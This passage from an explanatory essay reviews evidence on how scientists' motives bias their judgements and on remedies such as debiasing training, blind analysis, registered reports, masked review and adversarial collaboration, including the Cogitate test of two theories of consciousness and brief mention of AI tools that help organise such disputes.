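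The forensic experts who received their scores from Murrie and Boccaccini still did not recognise their bias, although feedback on a person's own judgements ought to be harder to dismiss. This is partly understandable, because a single score cannot reveal a bias. An expert who gave an offender a high score for the prosecution can say that the offender deserved it. The bias appears only when someone compares many experts on each side. To show one researcher her own bias, an experimenter would need her ratings of many papers, with welcome and unwelcome results randomly attached to the same methods. She might also be on her guard if she guessed the purpose.

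Teaching people how little introspection reveals did remove the blind spot, in that they no longer claimed to be less biased than others. When Pronin wrote, it was not yet known whether they would then try to correct their judgements.

Correcting biased judgements would be hard even for a willing researcher. In the earlier example, a researcher's wish multiplied her odds by four, so she believed a claim at 75% when the evidence supported 43%. She could correct this by dividing her odds by four if she knew the factor. But if she knew only that people in her position tend to be biased, she might assume a factor of four when she had no bias, and wrongly lower her estimate from 75% to 43%.

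### Training with games and courses

Early attempts to train people out of biases mostly failed. *Debiasing Decisions* describes two experiments in which a single training session did better. Participants played a computer game or watched a video about biases that matter in intelligence analysis, including confirmation bias and the bias blind spot. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. The games may have worked better because they also gave players practice and feedback on their own mistakes.

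Reducing bias by a quarter would be useful but would leave most of the problem. The reader in the earlier example, who had two small biases, ended up 81% sure of a claim when the evidence was evenly balanced. Her odds were about 4.4 to 1 when they should have been even. If training removed a quarter of that distortion, measured in log odds, she would end up at about 3 to 1, or 75% sure.

Researchers know little about how long the effects of training to reduce bias last or how widely people apply it. A 2021 review found only 12 studies that had tested people again at least two weeks later, and 11 of them used games or videos. Most found that the games still helped, and that they helped more than videos. Only one of the 12 tested whether people applied the training to different tasks and contexts.

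People in a laboratory usually know they are being tested, so they may watch for biases that they would miss at work. Researchers tried to avoid this with a field experiment. Graduate students played one of the games and, an average of 18 days later, worked on a business case about whether to go ahead with a race, where pulling out was the better choice. They did not know that researchers would use their answers to measure bias. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* reports that trained students were 29% less likely to choose to race than students not yet trained, and gave fewer arguments for racing. If 70% of untrained students had chosen to race, for example, about 50% of trained ones would have. The researchers cautioned that this was a single field experiment and needed replicating.

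Training can also help some experts. In an experiment published in 2025, analysts who assess national risks such as pandemics and floods showed less confirmation bias than students, both on questions about risk and on other questions. One training session reduced the bias in both groups. The analysts are probably the most like scientists of all the people in these training experiments, since they make expert judgements from uncertain evidence, but they do not usually have theories of their own to defend.

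Longer courses may have larger effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports on a semester of training in which students practised recognising when to apply certain rules of reasoning. These students showed less of every bias tested, except the gambler's fallacy (believing that a coin is due to land tails after several heads), than students in philosophy classes without the training. The difference was more than 0.8 of a standard deviation and lasted up to 16 months. A difference of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen trained student would do better than a randomly chosen untrained one about 71% of the time. However, the two groups may have differed from the start if students chose their own classes.

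People can make many of these errors without wanting any particular answer, so the results do not show that training helps people who do want one. Kahan's numerate participants could read a table correctly but tended to do so when the right answer suited their politics. A researcher trained to look for alternative explanations might likewise look for them only when she dislikes a result.

### Intellectual humility

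Intellectual humility is the willingness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong. Among the psychologists whose beliefs McDiarmid and his colleagues tracked, those who scored higher on it changed their minds slightly more after seeing the replication results. Unlike most evidence on reducing individual bias, this finding comes from researchers judging real studies in their own discipline. But nobody tried to make the psychologists humbler, so it does not show that greater humility would help.

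Humble people may also hold their opinions less firmly, in which case they should change them more. In McDiarmid's example, the psychologist should have given the replication 89% of the weight. If she had held her prior less firmly, with a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.145, she should have given it 94%. She would have moved further towards the replication without being any less biased.

Larger changes in belief were an improvement in that study because the psychologists as a group had changed their beliefs too little. For the researchers who ran replications themselves and changed their beliefs too much, being more willing to think they were wrong might have made the error worse.

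## Research procedures that limit the effect of motives

A researcher who cannot see her own bias can still follow a procedure that limits its effect on her results. The procedure leaves her motives unchanged but hides the information she would need to act on them, or gives some of her decisions to people with different motives. Which procedure helps depends on whether motives are affecting the study's design, the data analysis, a journal's decision whether to publish, or later arguments about what the result means.

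### Blind analysis

Looking for mistakes only when a result disappoints, as Richard Lucas did in his study of extraverts, can distort a finding even if every check is sound. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 10. The equipment has four faults, two that raise the reading by 1 and two that lower it by 1, so the raw reading is also 10. A researcher who expects 12 finds a fault that lowers the reading, corrects it and gets 11. She finds another, gets 12 and stops looking. Both corrections were right, but her answer is now 2 too high.

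In a blind analysis, researchers decide how to analyse the data before they can see the true result. With this method, the researcher in the example would have kept looking for faults until she thought she had found them all, because she would not have preferred one reading to another.

Physicists have hidden results from themselves since at least the 1930s, when Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His answer depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to set the angle near 340 degrees without revealing the exact figure, and he measured it only after finishing everything else. More recently, a team at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, using a clock that ran at a slightly wrong rate. Two physicists outside the team kept the true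 rate secret until the analysis was complete in 2021.

In *Blind analysis* (2015), Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued that biologists, psychologists and social scientists should plan their analyses without seeing the real results. A colleague or a computer program can add a secret number to every value, or swap the labels on the groups so that the analysts don't know which one received the treatment. The analysts decide which data to exclude and which statistical models to use before they see the real data. They can still try new analyses afterwards, as long as they tell readers which ones came later.

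Some indirect evidence suggests that physicists need procedures that limit the effect of motives. In *On the measurement of cosmological parameters* (2011), Rupert Croft and Matthew Dailey examined 28 published estimates of how much of the universe consists of dark energy, the unknown cause of its accelerating expansion. Only two were more than one standard error from the value that a leading satellite mission had reported. If the error estimates were right, about nine should have been, and the chance of two or fewer is about 0.2%. Astronomers may have stopped checking their results once they agreed with the satellite's. But the estimates were probably not independent, since astronomers often reuse one another's data, and some of the stated uncertainties may have been too large.

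In the best test of blinding outside physics, Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 120 teams analysing the same data on religion and well-being either to write down their plans in advance or to develop them on altered data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and the two methods took about the same time. The experiment gave the teams no reason to want a particular answer, so it can't show how much wishful analysis blinding prevents. Blinding might have helped in the dispute between Borjas and Breznau and their critics, who would have had to classify the disciplines before they knew which classification favoured them.

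### Registered reports

In a registered report, the journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect any data. If the referees approve, the editor promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow their plan. Blind analysis comes with no such promise, so a journal can still reject a paper because of its findings, and an author can still choose not to submit it. Referees of a registered report cannot mark down the methods for producing an unwelcome finding, because there is no finding yet. In Mahoney's experiment, referees who saw no results recommended the manuscript about as strongly as those who saw results they liked.

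Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The figure for ordinary papers is too high to be an honest record of what psychologists find. The share of hypotheses that tests confirm is

(share that are true × chance of detecting a true effect) + (share that are false × chance of a false alarm)

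If 46% of hypotheses are true, and researchers detect 90% of true effects and mistakenly find an effect in 5% of cases where there is none, they will confirm 44% of their hypotheses, as in the registered reports. To confirm 96%, they would need nearly all of their hypotheses to be true and at least a 96% chance of detecting each true effect. Many psychology experiments have had a 50% chance or less of detecting a true effect.

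However, authors may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Of the 71 reports, 41 were replications, and people often repeat a study because they suspect it was wrong. The replications confirmed their first hypothesis 39% of the time and the original studies 50%, so this explains only a little of the gap. The rest could come from p-hacking, from authors who never submit disappointing results or from editors who reject them. Only some of this is motivated reasoning, since an author who leaves a failed study unpublished may still accept its result.

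Registered reports do not seem to be worse papers in other ways. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to compare registered reports with ordinary papers on similar subjects. The researchers rated registered reports clearly higher for the rigour of their methods and about the same for novelty. Authors who choose the format may also be more careful, and the comparison can't separate the effect of their care from the effect of the format.

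### Hiding the authors' names

A referee may also want a paper to succeed or fail because of who wrote it. Journals can prevent this by removing the authors' names, which is called masked or double-blind review. In *Nobel and novice*, Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) tested how much names matter by inviting more than 3,300 researchers to review a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Some referees saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some neither.

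| Name on the paper | Referees who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureate | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Early-career researcher | 65% |

The odds of avoiding rejection were about six times as high under the laureate's name as under the novice's. It might be reasonable to give the name some weight, because referees cannot check everything in a paper and a laureate may be less likely to have made a mistake they can't see. The experiment does not show whether referees trusted Smith, wanted to please him or were afraid of looking foolish if they rejected his work.

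An author's fame probably has a smaller effect in ordinary reviewing than in the finance experiment. Andrew Tomkins and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment at a computer science conference in which only half of each paper's reviewers saw the authors' names. Seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds of a favourable review by about 1.6. In the finance experiment, adding the laureate's name to the anonymous paper multiplied the odds of avoiding rejection by about three.

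Masking authors' names takes little effort, but referees can sometimes guess the author from the topic or find the paper online. Referees also still see the results. Mahoney's referees were reacting to the findings, and the psychologist refereeing the failed replication would dislike it whoever had written it.

### Rivals who design an experiment together

None of these procedures affects which experiment a researcher chooses to run, and that choice can decide the outcome. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) describes a survey of more than 400 published experiments on consciousness by Itay Yaron, then a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University. An experiment's design alone was largely enough to predict which theory its results would support.

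An adversarial collaboration limits the effect of motives by giving a rival a say in a study's design. Kahneman promoted the idea after his dispute with Treisman, and he worked out the rules during a later dispute about the conjunction effect. In an example of this effect, many people who read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig argued that people stop making this mistake if they estimate how many of 100 such women fit each description. He also thought that they misread "bank tellers and feminists" as the two groups combined.

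Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) reported the joint experiments in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* and published their rules for others to use. The rivals first choose an arbiter they both trust to settle disagreements and collect the data. They then agree on a test. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least a little, and explains in advance how it would interpret a result that went against it. The arbiter writes this down so nobody can misremember it later. If one side relies on unpublished data, the first study includes a replication of those data. At the end, everyone writes one paper together.

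The rules of adversarial collaboration also require both sides to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may then propose another. Kahneman calls this the key rule, and it allows for the excuses that he and Treisman thought of as soon as they saw unwelcome results. A rival who decides that a test was unfair only after seeing the results may be right, but she must support her objection with a second experiment.

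In the conjunction dispute, asking for numbers was not enough to remove the mistake. With the wordings Hertwig preferred, it disappeared only when the experimenters also removed the filler items from the list of descriptions. Kahneman and Hertwig interpreted this differently, and others have continued the dispute. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, a 2021 repetition found the mistake with Linda but probably not with a second character, James, and found no support for Hertwig's idea about ambiguous wording.

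The method was also older than its inventors thought. According to an *Erratum* (2001), Edwin Locke had pointed out a similar earlier project, in which he worked with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, to settle a dispute about goal setting.

### What the participants report

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 87 people from 18 projects whether the effort had been worthwhile. Twenty-nine scholars from 13 projects answered, including three who had been arbiters.

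Most participants described the work as harder than an ordinary project, mainly because agreeing on methods took so long. Most also thought the study was better than their other work, and nobody thought it was worse. Conflicts were mostly absent or minor. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions. One scholar found it useful to agree on a good study beforehand instead of arguing afterwards about data that one side had collected.

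Few participants gave up a theory. Isch and colleagues asked whether "either of you" had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Because the question covered both sides, the 34% is not the share who changed their own minds. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their rival had moved towards them. Five complained that their rival had not moved enough. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side.

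Suppose that eight of the respondents had taken part in projects that one side clearly won. If winners and losers were equally likely to reply, the chance that all eight were winners would be 1 in 256. So if none of the eight reported losing, then probably either losers did not reply, some of them did not think they had lost, or the projects rarely had losers. One arbiter of several projects supports the last explanation. This arbiter had not seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not justified a complete change because both sides had exaggerated.

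The survey reached only people whose projects had led to a publication or were close to one. Isch and colleagues had found one project in which the rivals gave up and published separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The survey therefore missed people who fell out with their rivals, as well as those who refused to collaborate. Kahneman once proposed a collaboration to two friends who had attacked a paper of his, and they turned him down, one of them because a controversy would be more interesting. The favourable opinions of the studies also came from the people who ran them, and Isch and colleagues did not measure the quality of the studies or anyone's beliefs before and after the collaborations.

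Critics doubt that adversarial collaboration is very effective. Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that the few existing projects have not overcome bias and that their authors often agree only on the need for more research. *not quite adversarial collaboration* (2026) recommends bringing in outside experts who are not committed to the result, and argues that there is no advantage in calling them adversaries.

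People who have not taken a side are useful. One of the arbiters in the survey hid the experimental conditions from herself while she analysed the data, and participants recommended including junior researchers, who have less to defend. But an outsider has no special reason to look for the flaw that would embarrass one side. Mahoney's referees noticed his mistake far more often when they disliked the result. This suggests that a rival will find flaws that a neutral colleague misses, although the groups he compared were small.

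### A contest between two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate project, the largest published adversarial collaboration, tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory, developed mainly by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this broadcast. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness is the power of a network to influence itself. Its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

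The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the work, which began with a workshop in Seattle in 2018. Dehaene, Tononi and their allies helped choose the predictions and the design, and agreed in advance which results would count as passing or failing. Three researchers with no stake in either theory, Liad Mudrik, Lucia Melloni and Michael Pitts, led the project.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment. The 256 participants watched faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to respond to only a few of the pictures, so the researchers could distinguish seeing something from doing a task with it. The researchers scanned 120 people with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography,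 which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

The researchers tested three predictions for each theory:

| | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what we see | The front carries it | The back carries it, and the front adds nothing | The back carried both the category of a picture and the direction it faced. The front carried the category but little or nothing about direction |
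| How long the activity lasts | A brief burst at the front when a picture appears and another when it disappears | Steady activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | The front responded when pictures appeared, but not when they disappeared. Some places at the back stayed active throughout |
| Which areas act together | Brief synchrony between the front and areas that recognise faces or objects | Lasting synchrony between areas at the back | The planned measure supported neither theory. A further measure found brief links with the front, but no lasting synchrony at the back |

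A computer analysing the electrode recordings could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the brain and about 70% using activity at the front, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the 655 electrodes at the front showed the two-burst pattern that workspace theory predicted. The researchers could not easily blame their equipment for the missing pattern, because the same method found it in 10 electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

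Integrated information theory formally passed the test of how long activity lasts, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long a picture stayed on the screen. The researchers had agreed to a lenient rule that let a theory pass if its prediction held for any one of several features, such as category or direction. If a false prediction had a 5% chance of seeming to hold for each of four independent features, it would pass about 19% of the time. Failures under such a rule are therefore more informative than passes.

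The researchers kept the theorists out of most, but not all, of the data collection and analysis. According to ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the project's own account, Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, led one of the three sites that recorded from electrodes. This probably did not bias the comparison much, because other people ran the analyses and the theory's most important failure came partly from those recordings.

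### How each side explained its failures

Kahneman, who advised the project's leaders, warned them that the theorists would not change their minds, although both sides had promised to take unwelcome results seriously. When the results were presented at a conference in New York in 2023, Dehaene joked that he was following Kahneman's advice, Quanta Magazine reports. He pointed out that the front of the brain had responded to pictures people did not need to act on, as he had predicted. He later suggested that the second burst was missing because participants had let their minds wander before the picture disappeared.

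Boly said the results supported integrated information theory's general claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness. She thought the missing synchrony might be due to too few electrodes. Only 12 were in the early visual areas where the theory predicted synchrony, compared with 472 at the front. Supporters also suggested that the synchrony might occur at a lower frequency than they had predicted, and objected that the researchers had included electrodes that the agreed plan excluded.

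Some of these explanations may be right. Anyone can check the shortage of electrodes, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge it as a possible reason for the null result. Whether an explanation justifies keeping a theory depends on how likely the theory's supporter thought the explanation was before the test. Suppose a supporter is 90% sure of her theory and says beforehand that there is a 90% chance the electrodes are good enough to detect the synchrony if it exists. By Strevens's formula, her confidence should fall to 47% when they detect nothing. If she decides afterwards that the chance had been only 60%, her confidence falls only to 78%.

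Cogitate recorded the theorists' predictions but not their confidence in the test itself. A record of that confidence would have exposed any later revision of it. Agreeing to a test implies some confidence in it but doesn't show how much. Kahneman's account suggests that people agree to tests they later reject because they don't think carefully about them until they lose.

The experiment also could not have refuted the theories' central claims. In Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth explains that the predictions concerned where and when brain activity should occur according to each theory. Dehaene or Tononi could change those details and keep the rest, as Duhem's argument suggests. Seth considers this limitation unavoidable because the theories are too different to compare in any other way. Dehaene similarly complained that the experiment had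 not tested the mathematical core of integrated information theory.

### AI as an organiser of disputes

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (June 2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used large language models in a dispute about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a group of pictures. The models extracted the two camps' claims, identified where they conflicted and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. In two preregistered experiments, people overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority where the participants lived. The two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together after they saw the results. The paper does not compare the method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the clear results may explain more of this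 change than the AI does. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026), AI agents themselves argue for the rival theories, while a program chooses the experiment expected to be most informative.

### Do other people learn from it?

The agreement in that project is unusual. All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations produced messy results, and both sides made predictions that failed. One followed his claim that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do. Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec had found that old people spend more time regretting things they had not done. Kahneman replied that such regret is wistful and not very intense. Their joint experiment showed that it is mostly wistful but can be intense.

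Kahneman came to think that if neither side is likely to concede, the most useful experiment may be one that exposes weaknesses in both theories. He also thought that a collaboration can advance a science without changing the collaborators' minds, because other people can see which theory has weaknesses. Similarly, Seth said in Scientific American's *Where does consciousness come from?* that Cogitate probably wouldn't change the minds of either theory's proponents, but might let the wider community change its consensus.

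The immediate reaction gave little sign of this. According to Zimmer (2025), writing in The New York Times, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau reviewed the Cogitate paper for *Nature* and doubted that it tested the theories meaningfully. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Lau later said he did not have the impression that the results had affected the theories. But he has a theory of his own and had taken part in the original workshop, and in a small field many researchers who are not directly involved also have something to defend.

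Cost also limits how far the method can go. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that each project takes years, costs a great deal and covers only a few theories. A 2021 survey counted 29 theories of consciousness, and Cogitate took seven years without eliminating any. Even if every collaboration eliminated one theory, it would take 28 collaborations to leave only one. At $4 million each, the average for the five that Kahneman says the foundation is funding, they would cost $112 million.

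The Cogitate team has released its data, so anyone can check the analysis that integrated information theory's supporters disputed. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can place electrodes more densely and so test the excuse about missing synchrony. Tononi and Koch, who both support integrated information theory, co-wrote it. Another consortium, described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, has registered every theory's predictions and the Bayesian method it will use to weigh the results, which should leave less room for argument about what they mean.

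*Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), by a team working on the foundations of physics, proposes that rivals whose dispute no experiment can settle should agree beforehand on what would count as progress, and publish only if they achieve it. This rule would prevent joint papers that merely restate the disagreement, but it may also hide failed projects, which are missing from the survey by Isch and colleagues.

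Nobody has measured other scientists' beliefs before and after one of these projects, so the claim that those scientists learn from the projects rests mostly on Kahneman's and Seth's impressions. The closest evidence is McDiarmid's study of psychologists who read the results of large replications. Most had little stake in the findings, and when an effect failed to replicate they changed their minds far more than the rivals Kahneman describes, but less than they should have. However, those replications tested whether a single effect exists, which is easier to settle than which of two theories explains consciousness.
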